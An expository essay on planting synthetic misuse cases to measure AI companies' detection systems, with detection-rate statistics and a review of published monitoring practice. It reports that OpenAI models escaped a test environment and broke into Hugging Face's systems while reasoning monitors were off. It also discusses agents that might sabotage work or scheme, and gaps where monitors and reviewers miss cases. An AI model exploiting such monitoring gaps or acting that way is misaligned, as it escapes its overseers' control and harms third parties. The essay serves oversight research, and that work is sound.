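# Planted misuse cases as a continuous test of live detection systems

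## What planted misuse cases are and how they are used

A planted misuse case is a synthetic instance of misuse that an organisation puts into its own live traffic to test whether its detection system catches it. The people who made the case don't reveal what it is to the people or software monitoring the traffic. Older fields use the same method. In airport screening, for instance, software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. Companies that sell access to AI models particularly need this method because they monitor their traffic for fraud, hacking, weapons work and other forbidden uses, but can count only the cases they catch.

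A planted case is also called a canary. Engineers use the same word for a canary release, in which a few users get a new version of a program before everyone else. It can also mean a decoy password or key whose use reveals an intruder, or a marker string that dataset makers insert so that AI developers can find the dataset and keep it out of training.

Counting alerts is not enough to measure how well a detection system works. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day. Its monitor, the automated part of the detection system, flags 1,050 of them, and its reviewers, who judge what the monitor flags, confirm 50 as misuse. The other 1,000 are false alarms, meaning harmless traffic flagged as misuse. If there were 60 cases of misuse that day, the detection rate (the share of misuse cases that the system catches) was 83%, and the miss rate was the remaining 17%. If there were 5,000,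 the detection rate was 1%. The company's records would be the same either way, so it can't use them to work out the detection rate or the prevalence of misuse (its share of all traffic), which would be 0.006% with 60 cases and 0.5% with 5,000.

In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025), Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe a monitoring system at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They cite users' privacy and the volume of traffic as reasons against reading unflagged traffic to find missed misuse. Past cases don't help much either, because they include only misuse that somebody found. For example, Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and its automated safeguards or investigators had found every one of them.

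Planting avoids the problem by fixing the total in advance. A company that plants 40 cases and catches 30 has a detection rate of 75% on those cases, however common real misuse is. Forty is a small sample, and the rate applies to real misuse only to the extent that the planted cases resemble it. The company has to measure false alarms separately, on harmless traffic. It can plant cases once, as a single test, or continuously, as a standing programme. The argument for a standing programme is that detection systems keep changing, so a rate measured in March may no longer hold in June.

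### The stages of a detection system

Microsoft publishes the order of the stages for its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. Classifiers (models trained to sort content into categories) scan prompts and answers and label harmful content by category and severity. A second component scores the customer's pattern of use. Frequent or severe harmful content raises the score, as do signs of intent such as repeated jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its restrictions). Flagged material can then go to review, which another AI model does by default. An authorised employee may review the material if the automated review is inconclusive or unavailable. Once the evidence of abuse passes a threshold, the customer gets an email and usually a chance to explain. Severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension.

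A case can drop out of this sequence without anyone making a mistake. Microsoft says flagged material "may be sampled" for automated review, so some of it may go no further. Some customers also have approval for a modified arrangement without human review, and Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate. Microsoft could not learn how well detection works for those customers by sending a planted case from an ordinary account.

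When Anthropic launched a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, it added a summarising stage between the monitor and the reviewer. According to Sumers and colleagues, one model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), into a few hundred. A second step combines the summaries, usually those of a single user, into a report with a harm rating. The reviewer reads the report first and, if it seems to show a violation, opens the interactions it cites and a random sample of others. A confirmed violation leads to a warning or a ban. The team sensibly checked the harm ratings against the reviewers' judgments. But misuse that a summary left out would probably be missing from both, because the reviewers had started from the same summaries.

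Other systems act while the model is still answering. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, drawing on OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first picks out conversations about cybersecurity or biology. A second model, trained to reason about safety policy, then decides whether to block the response. There is also enforcement against the user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the safeguards around a later model as the model's own refusals, classifiers, and offline detection, and OpenAI concedes that they will sometimes stop legitimate work.

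Because cases pass through several stages, a reported detection rate should specify which stages it covers. Suppose the monitor flags 32 of 40 planted cases, reviewers uphold 24 of those, and the enforcement team acts on 20. The monitor's detection rate is 80%, but the end-to-end detection rate, the share of cases that pass every stage from first flag to final action, is 50%. Quoting 80% for the whole system would overstate its performance considerably. Of the 12 flagged cases that led to no action, 8 were lost in review, a problem that better classifiers would not fix.

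### What a planted case has to imitate

The easiest planted case to write is a single message that asks for something plainly forbidden. Much real misuse looks nothing like that. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, one case concerns a China-based studio with more than 20 dating apps. The studio used Claude to play the people its customers thought they were meeting. Over two weeks in April 2026 Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep the messages coming. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary roleplay or companion app, and the deception was not visible from inside any one exchange. (In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning did touch on the harm, but its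 replies stayed in character.)

A planted version of this case would need several linked accounts, innocuous instructions and a run of conversations over days. It would test whether the system connects them. Some of OpenAI's safety tests on self-harm and violence pose the same difficulty. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the user's intent in these tests is typically clear only from the wider conversation, not from any single message. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool for looking across conversations and presents detecting coordinated misuse, invisible in individual conversations, as one of its uses.

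Another case in Anthropic's report is harder to reproduce. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to help attack European political parties, media and think-tanks. The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the credentials that customers' software uses to access the model. The attacker's tool rotated among the keys, so the malicious requests were mixed with the key owners' own traffic. A new test account can't reproduce this because it has no other traffic. The company would have to plant the requests in the traffic of a busy customer who agrees to it, or use one of its own applications as a substitute.

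### The life of a planted case

Suppose an AI company wants to plant a copy of the dating-app fraud. The writer starts from the investigators' file and changes the names, wording and technical details, since otherwise the monitor might just match the old text. The copy has to keep the feature that made the original hard to detect. The writer also decides beforehand what will count as a detection. If the model refuses to play the persona, for example, the fraud fails without any action by the monitor or the reviewers, so a company that counts the refusal as a detection is not measuring how well they detect misuse. Cases based on known incidents also leave out any kind of misuse that has always gone unnoticed.

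Testers then send the case from test accounts. These accounts need a plausible history because detection depends on the account as well as the message. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher risk, and Microsoft's scoring depends on how often harmful content recurs. The same conversation could therefore be flagged on one account but not on another. Scripted characters replace the victims so that the test doesn't deceive any member of the public.

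Before the first message is sent, someone records in a register which accounts and messages belong to the case, when the messages will be sent, and what should happen. Only a few people can read the register, and none of them reviews flags. This secrecy helps make the exercise a blind test, in which the people or systems being tested cannot tell planted cases from ordinary work. In an open test, the people handling the cases know they are tests. An open test can show whether a reviewer is able to recognise a fraud, but not whether the same reviewer would have noticed it among many false alarms on an ordinary day. Keeping the test secret from staff is not enough to make it blind, because both people and monitors can learn to spot planted cases from small oddities.

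The register's second purpose is to distinguish tests from real misuse afterwards. In August 2026 Anthropic described a search through eleven months of traffic on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk for biological misuse. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. If the company had been unable to identify its own tests, it would have faced 1,197 apparent incidents, about 95% of which came from its own teams or red-teaming.

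After a set time, the scorer compares the register with the system's logs and records, for each case, whether the monitor flagged it, whether the summary kept the point, what the reviewer decided and what happened to the account. Recording only "missed" is of little use, because a miss at the first stage needs a different repair from a miss at the third. If a case leads to a ban, someone who holds the register has to step in before the case is reported any further. The final step in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a description of how its investigators work, is to share findings, where relevant, with governments and other partners, who should not receive reports of a fictional fraud ring.

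The last step is to remove the planted case from the misuse statistics, where it would inflate the count of real incidents, and from the enforcement records, where a ban on the test account could spread to customers who share its network address or payment details. The case also has to stay out of training data, which is easy to overlook because detection teams learn from what they catch. Anthropic's investigators, for example, use their findings to improve its classifiers. If a planted case is used this way, the monitor learns to recognize the test, and the next detection rate can rise even if the monitor is no better at catching real fraud.

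### Liveness checks

Some planted cases are deliberately easy to detect because they are liveness checks, which show only that the system is running. The best-known example is the EICAR test file, used to check antivirus software. According to EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, two antivirus research bodies developed this harmless file so that people could test their protection without a real virus. Antivirus makers choose to treat it as malicious. When a visitor opens AMTSO's *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware* page, the 68-byte file immediately starts to download. If the download succeeds, the visitor's antivirus program has the wrong settings or falls short of industry practice.

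If the program stops the file, the visitor has learned little, because a program that recognised this one file and no actual virus would also pass. AMTSO, a standards body for antivirus testing, says in *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018) that the file is for checking that security software is installed and active. The antivirus vendor Webroot compares it to the test button on a smoke detector, which doesn't test the detector's quality.

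Engineers who run large computer systems use a version of this test in which a missing alert signals a fault. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog*, a guide for users of a widely used monitoring tool, describes an alert that fires all the time and needs no response. If it stops, an outside service notifies the staff that the chain carrying alerts to them has broken, perhaps because of a wrong setting or an expired password. Without this check, the failure would be hard to notice, because staff would get no alerts whether the chain was broken or nothing was wrong.

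Anthropic had such a failure on its feedback platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the classifiers that block help with biological weapons and the logging. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. One crude planted request a day through that route would have exposed the gap within a day, but only if somebody had thought to include the route. Anthropic had not considered these platforms a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report. Listing every path by which traffic reaches the model is probably the harder part of a liveness check, since sending the request is trivial.

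A company should count liveness checks separately from the cases that measure the detection rate. If it plants 50 crude requests as liveness checks and catches all of them, then plants 50 realistic frauds and catches 20, the combined rate is 70%, which describes neither group. The company could also raise the combined rate just by planting more crude requests. The useful cases for measuring detection are those the system catches some of the time, because only their rate can both rise when the system improves and fall when it gets worse.

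## What a detection rate on planted cases can show

Suppose a company plants 100 cases of misuse in a month and its system catches 90. The system's detection rate on real misuse may still be far from 90%. Some of the gap may be chance, since another 100 cases written the same way might have produced 86 catches, or 94. Planted cases may also be easier or harder to catch than real ones. Planting more cases reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct for this difference.

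### The margin of error

Most people first learn to calculate a 95% interval as the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 90 catches in 100, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so the interval runs from 84% to 96%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this formula on simulated results with a known true rate. With 100 cases, intervals labelled 95% contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails at extreme rates. For example, 20 catches out of 20 give a margin of zero, as if the system could never miss.

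For small tests they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. To find the Wilson interval, take each possible true rate p in turn and keep those that would make a result of 90% unsurprising:

|0.90 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 100)

The rates that pass run from about 83% to 94%. In terms of misses, the system could be letting through 6% of such cases or 17%, nearly three times as many. The interval narrows slowly as the company adds cases:

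| Planted | Caught | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

A system that catches all 100 planted cases may still have a true miss rate of about 3%. At that rate, the chance of catching 100 cases in a row would be 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 5%. A shortcut for finding this limit is to divide 3 by the number of cases, which drug safety researchers call the rule of 3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that a drug that harmed none of its trial patients may still be harmful, and the rule puts an upper limit on the risk. To lower the limit on the miss rate to 1%, a company would have to plant 300 cases and catch them all.

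All these figures hold only if each case is a separate trial. Suppose the company wrote only ten scripts and made ten variants of each. If the system tends to catch either every variant of a script or none, the 100 cases provide little more information than ten would, and the interval should be closer to the one in the top row of the table. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for such clusters gave unreliable intervals when the samples were small. Writing more scripts is therefore a better use of time than writing more variants.

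### Noticing a decline

A standing programme is supposed to reveal when detection gets worse. Suppose a long record has established a rate of 90%, and the rate then falls to 80%, which doubles the misses. By convention, a test should have a 5% chance of indicating a change when there hasn't been one, and an 80% chance of detecting a real change (its power). To meet both conditions, the company needs about 85 planted cases after the fall. If it has no established rate and compares one period with the next, it needs about 200 cases in each, because chance affects both figures. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, takes about 315 cases with an established rate and about 685 in each period without one.

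These sample sizes are harder to reach once the company splits its results by type of misuse. If it plants 100 cases a month across ten types, each type gets ten. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a software package for analysing AI tests that reports no statistics on fewer than 15 cases. At ten cases a month, collecting 200 for each of two periods would take 40 months, by which time the detection system would probably have changed more than once. Also, if the company tests ten types separately at the 5% level and nothing has changed, there is about a 40% chance that at least one type will appear to have changed.

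Even with a perfect score, the upper limit on the miss rate is higher when a group has fewer cases. Ten catches out of ten are compatible with a miss rate of about 26%. A reasonable compromise is to choose in advance the two or three types for which a miss would do the most harm, plant most of the cases there, and report the other types only as a group. The mix of types in that group then has to stay the same from month to month.

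Testing in batches also means that the company learns nothing until a batch is full. Checking the figures every few days and stopping at the first significant result doesn't solve this problem, because every extra check is another chance for a fluke. The statistician E. S. Page published a better method in 1954, the cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which keeps a running score and updates it after every case.

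For planted cases, the score might rise by 6 points with each miss and fall by 1 with each catch, never going below zero. The company would investigate when the score reached 40. At a detection rate of 90%, ten cases bring one miss and nine catches on average, which lowers the score by 3 points, so it keeps falling back to zero. At 80%, ten cases bring two misses and eight catches on average, which raises the score by 4 points, so it climbs toward 40.

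With these settings, the score reaches 40 about once in 3,000 cases if the system is unchanged, and after 85 cases on average if its detection rate has fallen to 80%. Testing in successive batches of 85 gives a false warning about as rarely (once in 3,400 cases), but takes 106 cases on average to detect the same fall, because one batch in five misses it. It takes longer still if the fall begins partway through a batch. CUSUM's advantage is much larger when detection falls sharply. If the rate drops to 50%, the score reaches 40 in fewer than 20 cases on average, or within a week at 100 cases a month. The company can also lower the threshold to 30, which would detect the fall to 80% after about 60 cases but give a false warning about every 900 cases.

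### Multiplying the stages

When a case has to pass several stages, the detection rates multiply. Suppose the monitor flags 95% of planted cases, an automatic filter meant to discard false alarms keeps 60% of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what the filter keeps. The end-to-end detection rate is 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.80, or about 46%. Flagging every planted case would raise that only to 48%. If the filter kept 80% of the flagged cases instead of 60%, the rate would be 61%, but the company would have to check how many more false alarms reached its reviewers.

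Multiplying the stages' detection rates gives the overall rate only if each later rate is measured on the cases that passed the stage before. Testing each stage separately on all the cases can give the wrong answer. For example, half the cases might be blunt and half subtle. The monitor flags every blunt case and 80% of the subtle ones, or 90% overall. Reviewers, tested separately on all the cases, uphold every blunt case and 20% of the subtle ones, or 60% overall. Multiplying 90% by 60% gives 54%, but every blunt case and 16% of the subtle ones pass both stages, which makes 58% overall. The product is too low because the reviewers would have dismissed most of the cases that the monitor misses.

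Rates for later stages are also based on fewer cases. In the example with the filter, 95 of the 100 planted cases are flagged, 57 remain after filtering, and reviewers escalate 46. The reviewers' rate is therefore based on 57 cases, and its interval runs from about 69% to 89%.

Some stages take judgment to score. For example, a log doesn't record whether a summary kept the point of a conversation. If a company uses an AI model to judge this, the model's mistakes affect the detection rate. Arawjo warns against running statistics directly on such scores, even when the model agrees closely with human raters. If people also score a random subset, the analyst can estimate the model's bias and correct for it.

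### Error seeding

Software engineers faced a version of the problem in the 1970s, when they wanted to know how many faults remained in a program after testing. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report that the Polytechnic Institute of New York wrote for the US Air Force, credits the solution to Harlan Mills of IBM. Mills suggested planting known faults in the program and counting how many the testers found, an idea closely related to the capture-recapture counts that biologists make of wild animals. A software-testing guide from NBS, the US National Bureau of Standards, gives the formula:

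real faults = real faults found × faults planted / planted faults found

Suppose an engineer plants 50 faults, and testers find 40 of them along with 120 real ones. The formula gives 120 × 50 / 40, or 150 real faults, of which 30 are still in the program. This assumes that the testers found real faults at the same 80% rate as planted ones. If real faults are half as likely to be found, the testers found only 40% of them, so the total is 300 and 180 remain. The counts are 40 and 120 in both cases, so they can't show which total is right.

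An AI company could estimate misuse in the same way. If it catches 75% of its planted frauds and confirms 300 real ones in a month, the formula implies 400 real frauds. If real frauds are half as likely to be caught as planted ones, the actual number is 800.

Chance can also distort the estimate when the numbers are small. In an example from the Air Force report, a program has 80 faults of its own and 20 planted ones, and a tester finds 25 in all. If 5 of the 25 are planted, the formula gives the correct answer of 80. If 6 are planted, it gives 63, and if 4 are planted, it gives 105.

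Planting more faults can give more confidence. According to the NBS guide, an engineer who plants 99 faults, and whose testers find all of them and no real ones, can be 99% confident that the program has no faults. I would not ship a program on that basis, and the figure holds only if the planted faults are statistically similar to the real ones, a condition stated in the guide. According to the Air Force report, faults are probably not all equally easy to find. Differences in difficulty among the faults would probably make the estimate too low, because testers would find mainly the easy ones and the formula would effectively count only those. Two of the report's three models sort faults into classes of difficulty, which helps only if someone can tell which class each fault belongs to.

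### Whether planted cases are easier or harder

In later experiments with software faults, the detection rate on planted faults sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated the rate on real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) tested eight fuzzers, tools that try to crash a program by feeding it huge numbers of varied inputs. The fuzzers ran for the equivalent of more than 83 years on one processor and found most of the planted bugs in many of the programs. They found none of the 50 or more real bugs that other people had already reported in those programs.

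That result exaggerates the gap somewhat. Most of the real bugs were hard to notice without a memory-checking tool that the team did not use, and 17 of them needed program settings that the team never tried. But the team also found that the planted bugs were easier to reach. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 planted ones lay no more than one step from code that the fuzzers reached easily, because the planting software places bugs along routes it can already reach. Real bugs tended to be further away, partly because years of testing had already removed the easy ones. Planted misuse cases could also be too easy to detect if their writers work only from the company's incident files.

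Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, found the opposite error. They compared 38 real faults in a European Space Agency program with faults that engineers had planted by hand in seven smaller programs, trying to make them realistic. A randomly chosen test had, on average, a 14% chance of exposing a real fault and a 3.5% chance of exposing a planted one. The engineers' selection explains at least part of this difference, since they had thrown out 38% of the proposed faults as too easy to detect and 18% as too hard. Computer-generated faults, made by small mechanical changes such as swapping one operator for another, were much closer to the real ones in difficulty. In the space agency's program, sets of 100 tests caught on average 75% of the computer-generated faults and 77% of the real ones. Only that program had real faults, so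 the result may not carry over to others.

Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that an AI monitor's measured miss rate depends heavily on how the test cases are produced.

In a standing programme, the best cases for tracking change are those the system catches some of the time, so it makes sense to drop the very easy and very hard ones. But dropping them, as the engineers did with their faults, makes the rate on the remaining cases a poor guide to the rate on real misuse. A company that wants to measure both probably needs one set of cases of middling difficulty to track change, and another that follows the mix and difficulty of known misuse as closely as it can.

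### Misuse that nobody plants

Even if every planted case were a perfect copy of real misuse, the set would cover only the types that somebody thought of. Suppose those types make up 70% of real misuse, and the system catches 95% of them but only 20% of the rest. The true detection rate is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20, or 72.5%. If the company planted 1,000 cases and caught 950, the Wilson interval would run from 93% to 96%, more than 20 points above the true rate.

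If the company knows nothing about how its system handles the other 30%, it can only say that the overall rate lies between 66.5%, if the system catches none of it, and 96.5%, if it catches all of it. Even that range assumes the 70% figure is correct. The company can't work out the share from the misuse it has caught, because types the system is bad at catching will be under-represented there. It would need another source, such as a random sample of ordinary traffic.

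### What survives when the assumption fails

Missed cases are still informative. If the system misses 20 planted copies of a known fraud, it has a gap in detecting that fraud, whatever its detection rate on other misuse.

Changes in the detection rate on planted cases can also show whether detection of real fraud is getting better or worse, even when the two rates differ. Suppose the system always catches real frauds at half the rate of planted ones. When the rate on planted cases falls from 90% to 80%, the rate on real fraud falls from 45% to 40%. If the company took the planted rate as the real one, it would overestimate both the detection rate and the size of the fall, but it would be right that detection had got worse. This holds only if whatever weakened the system affected planted and real cases alike.

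Tracking the detection rate over time also requires the planted cases to stay comparable. This is difficult because reviewers and monitors may come to recognise reused cases, while new ones may be harder or easier than the old. Suppose the company replaces half its cases, and the system then catches 90% of the old cases and 80% of the new. The new cases may be harder, or the system may have learned the old ones. To check, the company can run both sets through a saved copy of the monitor from before any of the old cases were in use. If that copy also catches about 90% of the old cases and 80% of the new, the new ones are probably just harder.

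Comparing two versions of a monitor is easier, because both can read the same cases. Suppose the old version catches 80 out of 100 and the new one catches 88. If each had read a separate sample, this result would not be convincing, since a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about 12% of the time. But suppose both read the same 100 cases, and the new version caught ten that the old one missed, while the old one caught two that the new one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. (Reviewers can't be compared this way, because they would remember the cases.) For a fair comparison, both versions should also produce about the same number of false alarms, since a monitor can catch more cases by flagging more.

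Even a comparison on identical cases can mislead if one version benefits from something that only planted cases have. Bundt and colleagues think synthetic bugs are useful for comparing fuzzers, but their results include an example of this problem. The fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs. When they gave it a list of constants taken from the program under test, it found 655. Many of the planted bugs triggered when the input contained a particular four-byte value, and the list supplied those values. Neither version found any of the known real bugs.

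## What AI developers have disclosed

AI developers have published few of the numbers needed for these calculations. No developer appears to have reported a detection rate from misuse planted in live customer traffic, whether in a single test or a standing programme. The published figures come mostly from tests on synthetic text outside the live system. Companies have also reported that their monitors caught staff who were testing the models, but not how many of those tests the monitors missed.

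AI developers have disclosed that they monitor customers for misuse and also monitor their own AI agents, in case an agent sabotages its work or exceeds its instructions. These agents write code and run experiments inside the company with little supervision. A detection rate measured for one kind of monitoring is weak evidence about the other. Planting cases should be easier in the agents' traffic, because the company owns it and has no customers' privacy to protect.

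### Misuse by customers

The fullest public account of testing a misuse monitor is of a nuclear weapons classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The classifier is meant to separate conversations about developing such weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs written so that it could be shared outside the government. Anthropic's staff turned the list into the classifier.

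Testing the classifier was difficult because the NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some harmful and some benign, and ran these through the classifier. The NNSA checked the scores against the intended labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, labelling 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

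These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, because the only errors were misses, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts (3.8 / 5.2 = 0.73). If there were 400 prompts, about 110 were benign. By the rule of 3, a perfect score on 110 benign prompts is compatible with a false alarm rate of nearly 3%, or about 270 false alarms in every 10,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. The detection rate would have a 95% interval of about 92% to 97%. The measured rate may also be too high if the final score came from prompts that had already been used to refine the classifier, and the interval doesn't account for this.

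Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's live traffic, where it raised some false alarms. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. The summarising stage, which looks at several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic's explanation is that its synthetic prompts were clearly harmful or clearly benign, whereas real conversations often fall into grey areas.

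If the harmful prompts were also unusually clear, the 94.8% detection rate is probably too high, but live traffic could reveal only the problem with the benign prompts. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic. That may be true, but Anthropic can't have based that judgment on a count of the misuse the classifier missed. The share of misuse flagged also depends on how much traffic the classifier reads. If it read a fifth of the traffic, for example, it would flag only about 19% of nuclear misuse, even with a detection rate of 94.8% on what it read.

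The account includes one episode that resembles a blind test with planted cases. Some of Anthropic's red teamers were sending deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged the prompts as potentially harmful. The prompts were synthetic, the people who wrote them knew what they were, and the classifier had no list of them. The red teamers did not know that the classifier was running, so they could not have written their prompts to suit it. That is hard to guarantee in a planned test, because the writer usually knows what the monitor is meant to detect.

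A detection rate still can't be calculated from the episode, because Anthropic doesn't report how many prompts the red teamers sent or how many the classifier flagged. If Anthropic learned of the episode by looking through the flags, it would not have seen any prompts the classifier missed. With a record of every prompt sent, Anthropic could have calculated the rate. That rate would still cover only the classifier, because Anthropic doesn't describe how reviewers judged the flags or whether they could tell that the prompts came from colleagues.

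A developer may be planting cases without saying so. The cases must stay secret, but a company could report that it planted 400 last quarter and caught 290 without revealing what any of them looked like. If such programmes exist, the need for secrecy is a less likely reason for not publishing a detection rate than the embarrassment of reporting a low figure while competitors publish nothing.

Under official guidance, developers should provide evidence that their safeguards work, but they can largely choose the method. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must prevent, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The evidence can include red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks,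 and the institute wants third parties to gather or assess some of it.

The institute's examples don't include planted live traffic, although the list is open-ended and a standing programme would fit the call for regular reassessment. The examples suit the institute's subject, which is whether safeguards stop a user from getting harmful help from a model. A red team can test this by trying hard to get that help, but its success rate doesn't measure what share of ordinary misuse a company's reviewers notice.

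*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, deals with detection more directly. It recommends that developers periodically assess how well their misuse detection works, "including through red-teaming", and document their method for each distribution channel. Documenting each channel separately would help with failures like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the safeguards were off on only one route. The draft also says that few techniques exist for judging safeguards under real-world conditions. Planting misuse cases is one such technique, but the recommendations on detection don't mention it.

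### Misbehaviour by a company's own agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. An AI model reads each agent's trajectory, the record of its actions during a task, and people review the more serious alerts. According to the technology news site IT Brief UK, OpenAI had run the system for five months and monitored tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from red-teaming by staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals.

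The absence of top-level alerts could mean that no agent schemed or that the monitor can't recognise scheming. The red-teaming alerts show that the monitor caught many tests, and they could have helped to decide between these explanations if the total number of tests had been given. That total is also missing for Anthropic's nuclear episode.

OpenAI compares its monitor's results with one outside source, employee reports. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and others they had not reported. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. I think the objection is right, because a monitor that caught all the blatant cases and none of the subtle ones would still flag everything those employees reported.

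GovAI found that OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm that a misaligned agent (one pursuing goals its developer did not intend) might do. Each company checks whether its monitors flag them. Anthropic publishes the share that its monitors flag, but not the share that gets through the later filters to a human reviewer. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about this kind of monitoring.

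GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report what fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
2. report what fraction of synthetic attack transcripts the system sends to human review
3. report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate
4. report how long detection takes after an attack
5. make the synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand in for

Multiplying the second and third figures would give the share of synthetic attacks that end in an escalation. Measuring these two figures also requires a different test from scoring a monitor, which a company can do by running it on a file of synthetic transcripts. To find out what reviewers do with the same transcripts on an ordinary day, the company has to put them in the reviewers' queue without identifying them as synthetic, which makes them planted cases.

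Anthropic has been fairly open about not having tested its detection systems this way. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites reported catch rates of more than 80% for Anthropic's monitors. It also cites Anthropic's admissions that it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages, and that it occasionally updates its filters without checking the effect on detection. A changed filter could start discarding real attacks while the monitor's published rate stayed above 80%. Continually planting test cases and following them through to the reviewers might reveal such a failure.

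The later stages matter so much because people review only a tiny fraction of what monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the companies' figures. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. After automated filtering and summarising, people review about 50, which is one flag in 2,000 and at most about one transcript in a million. OpenAI's system escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding trajectories for review.

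At Anthropic, 99.95% of flagged transcripts never reach a person, so a flag on a synthetic attack is weak evidence that anyone would have seen it. The low review rate may still be reasonable, since most flagged transcripts are probably harmless and the filters are supposed to pick out the worst.

### Apollo's proposal to seed flaws

Pistillo and colleagues propose a measure that covers the whole sequence, from monitoring to human review. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all of its agents' activity, then report the share that neither the monitors nor the human reviewers identified. They want a US government standards body to develop the measure and companies to report the results to officials or in the safety reports that some laws already require. They cite US airport screening and clinical laboratories as precedents, since regulators already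 require tests of this kind there.

Seeding flaws across all activity matters because some of it may have no monitor. OpenAI has said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic falls outside its monitoring. But in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity testing, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues explain that the monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on those tests. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to more testing and training, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar expansion to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Feeding synthetic transcripts straight to a monitor can't expose such a gap, because doing so supplies the missing connection between the activity and the monitor.

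Apollo had already tested part of the sequence by seeding failures of varying severity into real agent trajectories and measuring how many got past two automated monitors, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody had yet run, or at least publicly shared, a comparable test of the human reviewers behind such monitors. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

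Officials could easily track a single miss rate over time, but unlike GovAI's separate figures, it would not show them which stage to fix. It would also be a poor way to compare companies, because each could plant flaws that are easier to detect. Pistillo and colleagues want independent third parties or government assessors to examine the companies' reports, but this would help only if they also examined the planted flaws.

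The report warns that such tests plausibly overstate real-world detection, because both human reviewers and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. A high miss rate would therefore be more informative than a low one. If a company misses half of its seeded flaws when its reviewers may suspect a test, it probably misses at least half of the real flaws of similar difficulty. The tests can also understate detection if the seeded flaws are unusually hard to find, as were the software faults that engineers planted by hand.

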